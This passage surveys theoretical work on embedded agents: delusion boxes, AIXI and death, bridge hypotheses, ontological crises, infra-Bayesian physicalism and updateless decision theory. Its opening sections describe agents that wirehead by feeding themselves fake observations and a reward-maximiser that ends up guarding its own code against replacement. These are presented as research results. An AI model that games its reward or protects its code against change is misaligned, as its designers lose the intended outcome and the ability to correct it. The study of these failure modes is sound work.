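An agent that wants to reach a goal as soon as possible also uses the box if it recognises the goal by its observations. Suppose the real goal takes 10 steps and the box can produce the right observations in 3. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the box is the better choice when P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to make them predictable.

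The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. It wants the history its prior considers least probable, since such a history rules out the most hypotheses. The box can't surprise the agent for long because the agent wrote the box's program. So not every goal about inputs leads to self-deception, although it is hard to see how a designer could use this goal to get a lamp lit. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and give few full proofs.

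The deluded agent's utility function still assigns the same values to the same inputs, and by that standard the agent is doing extremely well. The designer wanted a lit lamp and used the camera image as a sign of one, but the agent only ever valued the image. A guarantee that the agent will keep its utility function would therefore not help the designer.

### When the inputs stop

Suppose a robot running AIXI stands next to a hydraulic press and has watched it flatten boxes. We would expect the press to flatten the robot too, because we know the robot is made of metal. But AIXI's programs only have to predict its inputs. One program might predict that the images will stop when the robot climbs into the press, and another that the robot will still see the room from inside the closed press. Both fit everything AIXI has seen, because all its data comes from times when it was still receiving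 inputs.

AIXI may still be able to learn about such dangers. If a dent in the camera housing blurs the picture, programs that treat the camera as a breakable object will predict better than programs that don't. A teacher could also punish the robot for going near the press. Hutter thinks an AIXI robot would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. He leaves open whether it could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in. But AIXI's design doesn't specify that the camera and the computer behind it are objects like the boxes, so AIXI has to infer this from the effects of damage it survives.

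AIXI's hypotheses do include some in which its inputs end, because some programs stop printing. The probability that an environment ν assigns to a history x can then exceed the total it assigns to all one-step continuations of x:

L(x) = ν(x) − Σ_a ν(xa)

In this formula, a runs over the possible next symbols, and the missing probability L(x) is called the semimeasure loss. One common interpretation is that L(x) is the probability of dying after x. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, for example, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 ends the interaction half the time and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while always taking action 2 is worth 2·(1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3.

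This agent avoids death only because death is worth 0 and every reward is positive. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always taking action 1 is then worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent chooses action 2, which will probably kill it. Adding a constant to a utility function normally doesn't change an agent's choices. It does here because the constant is added only while the agent is alive, which changes the value of being alive relative to being dead. A reward function therefore implicitly sets U(w,∅), the value of worlds without the agent.

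Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They suggest treating the loss as ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst possible continuation. In the perilous environment, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every later step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it to the safe action. The rewards and the environment are the same in both calculations. The agent's attitude to its own end depends on how we fill in histories that stop, and the inputs it receives don't determine how to do that.

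Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, and they include the current program in what the agent observes. They compare an ordinary reward-maximiser with a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 whenever its program is still the original. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that always makes the delusion box output 0. The reward-maximiser can give itself a reward of 1 at every step as long as nothing replaces its program, so its best policy is also the survival agent's best policy. An agent that started out maximising rewards for lighting lamps would end up just guarding its own code. The agent is still not fully part of its world, because its program runs on an infinitely fast computer outside the environment.

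### Missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI considers only computable environments, but is not itself computable. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, which means that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but we couldn't tell when it had settled. A program that simulated the whole world, including AIXI, would have to compute AIXI's actions, and no program can do this in general. So none of AIXI's hypotheses completely describes its own world. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who acts on the game through the controller and never has to think of himself as part of it.

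This may not matter for a robot alone in a room, because its programs take its actions as given. Two robots running AIXI could also predict each other while their inputs were identical, since a short program can model the other lever as moving whenever this one does. But when their inputs differ, each robot has to predict what AIXI would do with inputs it hasn't received, and the correct hypothesis about the other robot is, in general, not among the programs it considers.

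An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its inputs, as if one set of laws produced both, but this can fail in a very simple environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves this for such an agent, called "joint AIXI". The agent outputs 0 or 1, and its reward is always the same digit. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, so it doesn't learn the rule. The original AIXI, which doesn't predict its own actions, does learn it, because its probability for the same run stays above a fixed positive number.

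However, the proof relies on an adversarially chosen sequence of actions, which can't be computable. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so the theorem doesn't show that it would behave badly in practice. If joint AIXI's predictions are rescaled at each step so that their probabilities add up to 1, they converge on the truth in every deterministic environment that its hypotheses cover, whatever the actions. Whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

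Another repair makes the hypotheses as powerful as the agent. In "reflective AIXI", the hypotheses are machines that can consult a special oracle, which lets them answer questions about other machines that consult it. The agent is then at the same level of uncomputability as its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is underappreciated, though it still assumes unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of oracle for agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings. Because the true universe is among these hypotheses, the agents' predictions converge on the truth. These agents reason as evidential decision theory recommends, so two copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would otherwise gain by betraying the other.

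These repairs help an agent predict a world that contains it, but they don't change its goal. Each copy in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates because that raises its own reward. It would still want to take a unit of reward from the other copy if doing so weren't evidence that the other would do the same.

### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tries to keep the agent's goal attached to the world by calculating utility in two steps. The agent first finds the program q₀ that best explains its history h:

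q₀ = arg max_q P(h | q)·ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability of the history according to q, and ρ(q) is the prior probability of q, which is higher for shorter programs. The programs have internal states, such as whether a lamp in another room is lit. If z is a history of these states, the agent then calculates

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀)·u_{q₀}(h,z)

The function u_{q₀} measures how good it is for the world to have gone as z describes, and the sum averages this value over what the agent thinks might have happened. Utility is still a function of the history, but the history is now evidence about the things the agent values.

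In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. At each step the agent guesses where the switch will be at the next step, and it gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It normally sees the switch, but it can also choose to see whatever it likes, which is a simple form of delusion box. An agent that watches the switch can predict it for certain three times out of four and guesses the fourth time, so its average utility is

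(3/4)·1 + (1/4)·(1/2) = 0.875

If the agent uses the box all the time, it can no longer follow the switch and its average utility falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. If its utility had depended on whether its guess matched what it saw, it could have used the box to make them match and scored 1 at every step.

The result depends on the agent's need for information. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment can predict everything without looking, so it places no extra value on continuing to observe. He also relies on examples and doesn't prove that all agents of this kind avoid delusion.

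Hibbard does prove that an agent will not choose to change its utility function. When the agent considers replacing its way of choosing actions, it scores the replacement by its present utility function. A replacement could score strictly higher only if, in some later situation, it chose better by that function than the agent would have. But the agent already chooses whatever is best by that function, so there is no such situation.

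The proof assumes that the agent discounts geometrically, that it changes itself only for a strict improvement, and that the environment can neither read nor write its program. The first assumption excludes the agent that wanted to fix its discount weights, and the third excludes a bystander who offers to light the North lamp if the robot erases its goal. The proof also assumes that the agent has a single future history, so it does not cover copying. The proof works for any utility function over histories, so it also applies to a reward-maximiser with a delusion box.

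A model-based goal can also change without the agent changing its utility function. The designer doesn't know what the learned model will look like, so the goal begins as a specification, such as a text description or a set of images, which the agent must match to something in the model. Hibbard's example is a goal of keeping "John Smith" healthy. The model may contain nothing that fits, or several things that do, and the match may shift as the agent learns more. This approach works only if the designer already knows something about the environment. Hibbard thinks that is realistic for the physical world, but he leaves the matching to existing research on recognising people and objects. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

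The specification in the switch example is "the environment variable that is observed". If both robots ran this agent, each would match the phrase to the switch in its own room, and they would want different things again. "John Smith" avoids this because it refers to the same man for both robots. "The North lamp" would avoid it too, but only if the robots could use their models to tell the two lamps apart. Robots that have seen only identical rooms might have a model containing "the lamp I see" and "the other lamp", and they would not know which one the designer meant.

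## How can values about the physical world be tied to an agent that must find itself in it?

A robot whose model contains only "the lamp I see" and "the other lamp" can't pursue a goal about the North lamp until it works out which of them is the North lamp. It needs a bridge hypothesis, which links the agent's observations to particular parts of the physical world and its commands to the movements they cause. A bridge hypothesis involves more than a centre, because even a robot that knows it is in North has to work out whether a bright patch in its camera image comes from a lit lamp or a scratch on the lens.

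### Matching colours to tiles

Discussions of bridge hypotheses, including *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, use an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai believes it is a black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid, where every tile is white, grey or black and changes according to fixed laws. It interacts only with the four tiles that share an edge with its own. But its inputs are patches of cyan, magenta and yellow, which arrive four at a time and which it believes come from these neighbours. To predict the next four colours, Cai needs laws for the tiles and a rule for which tile produces which colour.

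Cai can make the laws simpler by making the bridge rule more complicated. For example, the patch for the tile above Cai has been yellow, yellow, cyan and yellow. Hypothesis A uses one colour code for all four patches, in which white looks yellow, grey looks magenta and black looks cyan. On this hypothesis, the tile above Cai was white, white, black and white. It stayed white after the first step but turned black after the second, so its own state doesn't determine its next one, and the laws must also refer to other tiles. Under hypothesis B, the tile goes from white to grey to black and back to white. That law is simpler, but the bridge rule needs an exception, because grey has to look yellow in this patch and magenta in the others.

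Now suppose Cai wants the top middle tile to be white. At the second step it sees yellow. Under A the tile is white and Cai has what it wants, while under B the tile is grey and it doesn't. The utility function v(w) is the same in both cases, but Cai has different beliefs about which of its experiences indicate that the tile is white.

If Cai gives shorter hypotheses more weight, as AIXI does, its belief also depends on how the designer counts bits. Suppose A needs 30 bits for its laws and 5 for its bridge, while B needs 20 and 15. Both total 35 bits, so they get equal weight. If bridge bits counted double, A would have 40 bits and B 50, making A 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely as B. If bridge bits didn't count at all, B would be about a thousand times as likely as A. Further observations could correct a bad starting point only if the two hypotheses predict different colours from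 then on.

The bridge also includes Cai's position. If a larger grid contained a second tile with the same surroundings, Cai could be certain of the laws and the colour code and still not know which of two bridges was right, one for each tile. The robots' p measures this kind of uncertainty.

The discussion under the essay adds that, for an agent that can die, a complete bridge hypothesis should cover the physical states in which the agent receives no data. A robot next to the hydraulic press could then use what it knows about metal to predict the end of its own inputs. It would have to get this prediction right in advance, because it could never check it afterwards.

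### Could an agent do without the bridge?

*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* calls them "extremely awkward". Besides the problem of counting bits, a bridge hypothesis that works for one kind of brain may fail when the agent expands its visual system onto new hardware. The essay therefore looks for ways to avoid bridge hypotheses.

An agent needs both observations and hypotheses, as well as the bridge that connects them. If Cai had no hypotheses, it would experience colours forever without expecting anything. If it had no observations, its hypotheses would never change. If it had both but no bridge, it would collect data without using it. This seems true of any agent that learns about a world beyond its inputs.

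A more attractive idea is that the agent needs a bridge hypothesis only temporarily. A physical agent that completely understood the world would also understand itself as a physical object, and its model of its own experience might then merge into its model of physics. The essay replies that a unified world doesn't have to be modelled by a single process, just as having one Earth doesn't make one leg best for walking. This argument supports only the claim that separate models may be useful. The case of the robots in North and South provides a stronger argument, because a robot with a complete physical model of their building still couldn't tell which camera is its own. An agent without a duplicate could calculate what every camera in the world would show and look for the one that matches its inputs. But the calculation would use a rule for turning physical states into images, which is most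 of what a bridge hypothesis contains.

The essay's author doesn't know what a single process that combined perceptions and expectations would look like. A commenter suggests the mirror image of AIXI, an agent that knows only about the world and records each perception as a change in its world-model. That would remove the separate stream of observations, but the robot in North would have to record "the North camera registered light" while the robot in South recorded the same thing about the South camera. Each robot would therefore need something to supply the right name, as the colour registers do in Teller's robots. Another commenter proposes giving the agent an innate model that contains the bridging rules and mapping all other hypotheses onto it, which would move the rules but not remove the need for them.

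Updateless decision theory, which doesn't update hypotheses at all, is the only framework the essay describes as promising, but the essay's author doesn't claim to understand it well enough to judge.

### When the world-model changes

So far, the agent's goal has referred to something in its model, and the difficulty has been matching that thing to its inputs. Another difficulty can arise if the agent replaces the model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum theory, its new model may not include atoms, and in that case the old function assigns no value to any of the new states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the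 set of things that exist according to a model.

A goal about inputs avoids the crisis, because the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. But inputs are usually only a proxy for what a designer cares about, so de Blanc tries to translate the old utility function into the new model.

His method works for models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of going from each state to each other state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

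U₁(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s)·U₀(s′)

with the sum running over the old states s′.

To find a good map, he requires that either model can simulate the other. Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. It should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The translation back uses a second map, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. The models should also agree about observations. De Blanc measures each disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero when Q matches P and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation. Following his description in words, the best maps minimise

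Σ_x [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The table below gives its best result from ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the old second place.

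| New place, from the left | Old place it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Second or third, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's own goal translates as most people would expect. With the other goal, the middle of the corridor gets half the value of success, although the original goal did not include partial success. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors.

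An ontological crisis is a different problem from a change in what "me" or "here" refers to. When a robot moves from North to South, "my lamp" still has a meaning in its model but refers to another lamp. The agent that wants a certain temperature will be unable to apply its goal once atoms disappear from its model, even if that goal is impersonal and the agent never moves. Replacing "my lamp" with "the North lamp" fixes the first problem but not the second.

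The two problems can also combine. In the corridor, the states are already the agent's own positions. Suppose instead that a robot's old model contains a single room, and its goal is "the lamp is lit". It then learns that there are two rooms, each with a lamp, and that it may be in either. To predict the robot's observations perfectly, the map must send every new state in which the robot sees a lit lamp to the old state "lit". The translated goal is therefore "the lamp in my room is lit", so two such robots in different rooms would want different lamps lit. The designer may have meant the North lamp or both lamps, but the old model had only one lamp, so it couldn't distinguish these goals.

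De Blanc suggests that in practice a designer could list many possible models and have the translations made before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a utility for every state in every model on the list. *Values*, an online introduction to how agents represent what they want, warns that some changes of model may have no sensible translation.

### An agent computed by its environment

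In Ring and Orseau's work on the delusion box, the environment could overwrite the agents' programs, but the agents still ran on a computer outside it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this last separation in two steps. They first store the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can change both. Then they let the environment run the code too, so the agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides.

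At this point actions and observations drop out of the mathematics. Let π₁ be the agent's initial program, and let π_t be what the environment has turned it into by step t. The best agent is the program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) · [γ_t·u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)]

The sum runs over everything the program could become at step t, and ρ gives the probability of each result. The utility function u scores the sequence so far, and γ_t is the weight of step t. Without the length limit l, the best program might be infinitely long. In practice, l is the number of bits the programmers are willing to write.

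Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern, its "heart", and u is 1 at each step while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy it. If an unprotected heart has a 50% chance of surviving each step, it lasts one further step on average. If some arrangement of the surrounding cells raises the chance to 90%, it lasts nine further steps on average. A designer who cared equally about every step should therefore choose that arrangement.

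The agent in this example doesn't need to contain the utility function. Orseau and Ring point out that u and γ determine which program is best but may not appear in that program. So even the weakest sense of stability, an unchanged formula in memory, may not apply. The standard by which someone else chose the program is what stays fixed. The agent also doesn't need to represent its own position or reason about itself, unless doing so helps it score well.

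Self-location returns, however, as a choice the designer makes when defining u, because the designer has to say where to look. Orseau and Ring describe π_t as a window onto the part of the environment that u uses. The window could stay on the original cells, which would make the goal about a place. It could follow the heart as it drifts across the grid, but then the designer needs a rule for what counts as the same heart and what to do if there are two. It could also cover the whole grid, as in a goal of maximizing the number of live cells, which would make the utility impersonal. Orseau and Ring ask "Who is the agent?" and leave the question open.

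More recent work on embedded agents leaves a similar gap. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as a computation simulated by an environment that can simulate any algorithm. It describes the agent's capabilities by its inputs and outputs, written as a finite string. The robots in North and South have the same string, so the string identifies their program but not their room. A hypothesis of Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI that describes a building with two robots must still specify which robot's actions and inputs it predicts.

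### Valuing computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to do without the bridge by changing what the agent's hypotheses are about. They object that AIXI's hypotheses privilege the observer. No observer has a special role in physics, so a program that predicts one robot's inputs has to contain both the laws of physics and a description of where that robot is and how its camera works. Kosoy and Appel think this description is probably longer than the laws. Privileging the observer also makes strange hypotheses simple to state. "If every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short addition to a program about pixels, even though throwing a towel over a camera shouldn't affect physics.

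A hypothesis in their theory is a joint belief about physics and about what various programs would output. A procedure called the bridge transform then derives from this belief which programs the universe is running. The idea is that if the universe runs a program, something physical depends on that program's output.

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. It believes that a lamp will come on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. Whatever the output, the lamp has at least a 0.2 probability of coming on and at least a 0.1 probability of staying off. These minimums add up to an overlap of 0.3, which is the part of the lamp's behaviour that need not depend on the program. The theory therefore gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the universe isn't running the program.

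The example works only if the agent is unsure about the output. Kosoy and Appel represent this uncertainty as a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. This approach to uncertainty is called "infra-Bayesian". With ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

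The agent's loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed) depends on which computations run and what they output. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations simulate the physics that defines "diamond". This addresses ontological crises because each hypothesis can have its own physical states while the values stay attached to computations. Kosoy and Appel considered translating each hypothesis into a fixed set of valued states, much as de Blanc does, but regard this as another bridge rule with the same problems.

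The robot example no longer requires the probability p. Both robots run the same program on the same inputs, so one computation happens in two places. The agent decides what that computation outputs, and it can see that the output "pull" lights both lamps.

The agent still has to locate itself, and it does so by knowing its own program. A selfish agent's loss function has to mention the agent's source code. An unselfish agent's loss function, such as one about Alice's happiness, doesn't have to, but the agent must still know which program's output it is deciding. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that rewriting their agent's starting beliefs as beliefs about inputs would require including the source code in them. The agent starts out with the information about itself that a bridge hypothesis would supply, instead of having to learn it.

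Kosoy and Appel suggest that when a selfish agent has several copies, its loss should depend only on the best-off copy. In Dai's copying case, the best-off copy gets 2 units under option B and only 1 under option A, so the agent prefers B before the copying and still picks it afterwards. The conflict disappears because the goal now refers to everyone who runs the program. Kosoy and Appel admit that this definition is somewhat arbitrary. An agent that cared only about the best-off copy would also ignore any misery among the rest.

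The monotonicity principle, that running more computations can never make things worse, is a less arbitrary part of the theory. Suppose a selfish agent without memory can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It may prefer one to the other, but having both must be at least as good as having either one alone, and having neither must be at least as bad. For such an agent, no outcome is worse than death, and an extra copy never does any harm.

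The principle follows from a limit of the bridge transform. The transform can show that the universe is running a given computation, but never that it isn't, because a closer look could reveal small details that depend on further computations. An agent that prepares for the worst must therefore allow that any computation it dislikes is already running. Nothing it does can rule this out, so its dislike doesn't affect its choices.

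The obvious objection to the principle is that people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel prefer to reply that only a perfect physicalist has to obey it, and people are not perfect physicalists. They add that a theory of imperfect physicalists might need predictions about which of several copies "I" will experience being, which would bring back self-locating belief. They also reply that nobody can be certain that death is the end, so a preference for dying may express a belief about what comes after. This is hard to apply to Nolan's crusader, who could prefer an empty world to a miserable one without expecting anything to follow it. Finally, they consider accepting the principle, and argue that an AI system that obeyed it might still serve its users well, since it would go wrong mainly when every alternative to destroying everything was even worse.

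*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle by changing the transform so that it starts only from the possibilities in which no more computations run than the hypothesis requires. An agent can then treat a computation as not running and prefer that it not run. Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar repair but expected it to interfere with learning, because a more detailed description of the world would no longer be guaranteed to narrow down which computations are running.

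### Goals as predictions

The designs above all start with a utility function and then connect it to the world. A 2026 proposal instead defines the goal in terms of the agent's beliefs. It divides the world into the agent, its environment, and the observations and actions that connect them. The agent's world-model includes a self-model, which represents the agent and its relation to its environment. Under this proposal, the agent's goals are the events in its self-model that are probable only because the agent will act to bring them about.

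For example, a robot may assign a probability of 0.95 to the North lamp being lit tonight because it predicts that it will pull the lever. If it didn't pull the lever, the probability would be 0.05. Lighting the lamp then counts as a goal. Tomorrow's sunrise is more probable, but it isn't a goal because it will happen whatever the robot does.

This definition needs some refinement. The robot's motor will probably get warm, and will do so only if the robot acts, but the robot isn't trying to warm it. People can also have goals they don't expect to achieve, such as winning the lottery when they buy a ticket.

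The proposal also gives up the separation between world-model and utility function. If the robot discovers that its arm is broken, it stops predicting that the lamp will be lit, so by this definition it loses the goal. With the usual separation, it would still want the lamp lit and would look for someone to repair the arm. A defender could reply that the robot keeps the goal if it predicts that it will get the arm repaired, but then the goal lasts only as long as the robot expects to succeed.

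If goals are predictions about the effects of one's own actions, the robot's position matters even before it chooses an act. Until it knows which room it is in, it may have no definite goal about the North lamp, because it can't tell whether its lever affects that lamp. With the impersonal v(w), the robot has a definite goal even if it doesn't know its room.

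## Can choosing a policy in advance replace self-locating belief?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) offers an agent with an impersonal goal a way to act without first estimating where it is. The agent asks which policy would produce the best world if it were followed everywhere the agent exists. A policy π gives an action for every observation the agent might make, and its value is

EU(π) = Σ P(w)·v(w,π)

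Here w is a possible world with the agent's own choices left open, and P(w) is its prior probability, before the agent has observed anything. v(w,π) is the impersonal utility of the outcome in w if every instance of the agent follows policy π. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, then does what that policy prescribes for the agent's present observation.

The formula contains no probability of being at a certain place. If a world contains two robots, both contribute to one outcome, and v assigns that outcome one number, so there are no separate values for each robot to weight by such a probability. The agent also doesn't need to know which instance it is, because the policy gives the same instruction to every instance that observes the same thing.

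### Finding oneself in a program

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the idea using a decision algorithm S. S has access to its own source code, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y. A possible world is a program that calls S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. To evaluate Y, S computes how the program would run if every call to S with the input X returned Y. It also takes into account subroutines that are logically equivalent to S, such as a copy that someone runs to predict it.

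A program for the robots' building would call S twice with the same X, once for the arm in North and once for the arm in South. S has to recognise both as calls to S, but it never has to decide which of the two it is. Knowing its own program takes the place of a bridge hypothesis, as it does for Kosoy and Appel's agent.

Dai's utility function is more general than the formula above. It assigns a value to a whole list of histories, one for each program the agent cares about. It reduces to a sum of probabilities times utilities only if the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others. Such a sum can't represent an agent that wants a lamp lit in at least one of two possible worlds. Dai also leaves open two large problems, which are how S can form beliefs about consequences it can't calculate and how to translate values about the physical world into preferences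 about programs.

An agent that never updates its prior can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Under the best policy, the agent states 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. Its answer after a red ball affects the score only in worlds where a red ball came first, and in those worlds four of the remaining nine balls are red. The best policy therefore gives the same probabilities as ordinary updating.

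The essay *SUDT* introduces a "simple updateless decision theory" that leaves out the programs. In it, a decision problem consists of the possible worlds with their prior probabilities, the situations in which the agent has to choose, the actions available in each, the outcome of each policy in each world, and the utility of each outcome.

One of its examples uses a coin that lands heads with probability 1/1000. If it lands heads, a million copies of you wake up in green rooms. If it lands tails, one copy wakes up in a green room and the rest in red ones. Everyone in a green room has to guess how the coin landed. The world goes well if the guess is right and badly if it is wrong. The policy "guess tails" succeeds with probability 999/1000, so you should guess tails.

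An agent that counts copies will update strongly on seeing a green room. Its odds in favour of heads become

(1/1000 × 1,000,000) : (999/1000 × 1)

or about 1,000 to 1. If it also assumes that its guess settles what every copy does, it will guess heads, and this will turn out badly in 999 cases out of 1,000. A commenter objects that such an agent takes full responsibility for a decision it shares with everyone else in a green room. If it divides the responsibility by the number of people choosing, the million cancels out and tails is again the better guess. *SUDT* allows that 1,000 to 1 may still be the right odds to believe if you are merely curious about the coin.

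### What the robots can achieve

The two robots with the impersonal goal make the same observations, so any policy gives them the same instruction. Always pulling and always waiting are both worth 0. If each robot draws its own random numbers and pulls with probability p, they succeed when the robot in North pulls and the robot in South doesn't, which has probability

p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. A coin toss that both robots could see wouldn't help, because both would respond to it the same way.

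The earlier calculation with credences gives the same figure, but UDT reaches it without assigning probabilities to the rooms. Robots that know their rooms can follow the policy "pull in North, wait in South" and succeed every time. UDT would choose that policy if the robots' observations allowed them to follow it. Choosing a policy in advance keeps both robots working for the same v(w), but it doesn't give them information about which room they are in.

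Suppose each robot passes a sign that names its room correctly with probability r, where r is at least 1/2 and the errors are independent. The best policy is to pull after a "North" sign and wait after a "South" sign. It succeeds when both signs are right, so its value is r². This is 1/4 when the signs are random, 0.81 when one in ten is wrong, and 1 when they are always right. Under UDT, a robot can follow this policy without forming a credence about which room it is in, but it still needs the sign as evidence.

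### Paying after the coin has landed

In the robots' case, an ordinary calculation with credences can match UDT. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced a problem in which the two approaches disagree. Omega, a trustworthy being that can predict your decisions, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails. It therefore asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

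Judged before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

(1/2)·(−$100) + (1/2)·$10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that updates gives tails a probability of 1 once Omega has told it the result. Paying then costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. UDT pays because it keeps giving the heads world a weight of 1/2. Its prediction of what Omega does in that world depends on what its own algorithm returns after tails.

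Omega doesn't have to be infallible. If it predicts either choice correctly with probability r, the policy of paying is better on average by 5,000(2r − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive as long as r is above 50.5%.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* offers a more familiar version. A lottery van comes to your house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owe Bob $100. But others point out that you will see Bob again and may want him to do you similar favours, whereas Nesov's story has no such benefit.

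A symmetrical variant removes the gamble. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. An agent that would pay after either result ends up with $9,900 for certain. An agent that updates on the result, and treats what it would have done after the other result as fixed, refuses either way and gets nothing.

It is hard to imagine what an agent is thinking when it hands over $100 in Nesov's original case. It might regard all the possible worlds as equally real and be pleased about the $10,000 in one of them. It might think that only one world is real but still care about the others. Or it might care only about the actual world, and there only about doing the right act, meaning the one that scores highest on an evaluating function its designers fixed when they built it. In that last case, the prior probabilities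 are just numbers in the function and no longer represent the agent's beliefs.

An agent of the last kind resembles a deontologist, someone who judges acts by rules and not by their results. In a sense, Omega can't mug it, because it loses $100 but gets the only thing it values, which is having done the right thing. If its designers build it before the toss and collect whatever it earns, they should want it to pay.

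The agent behaves identically under all three interpretations, so we can't tell from its choices which is correct. The interpretations differ in what stays the same when the agent learns how the coin landed. An agent that cares about other worlds keeps that concern, while one that only follows a rule keeps the rule. The rule-follower's goal is about its own actions, like the twitch-bot's, so the designers can't infer from the goal's satisfaction how much money they have made.

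### When an agent would leave itself alone

An agent that already does what it would have committed to in advance seems to have no reason to rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) investigates when this is true. It says that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent isn't motivated to change them. The paper describes its theorems as mathematical sketches.

In this model, a policy is a table that pairs each observation with an action, and a self-modifying action overwrites some of the entries. Each self-modifying policy has an effective policy, which produces the same outward behavior without self-modification. A robot following the effective policy would pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron and then behave as the rewired robot would have.

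Policy fairness requires a policy's utility to depend only on its effective behaviour. UDT then never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because the effective policy is also available and just as good. Some such condition is necessary, since an environment could otherwise punish agents for not modifying themselves. The bystander who will light the North lamp only if the robot really erases its goal violates policy fairness, assuming he can tell when the robot is pretending.

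Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust or distrust. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking in each situation and needs to trust choices it can't yet predict. They therefore turn to Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, which uses the prior but chooses only the response to the observation the agent has just made. Dai later replaced it with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy, because he found that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself.

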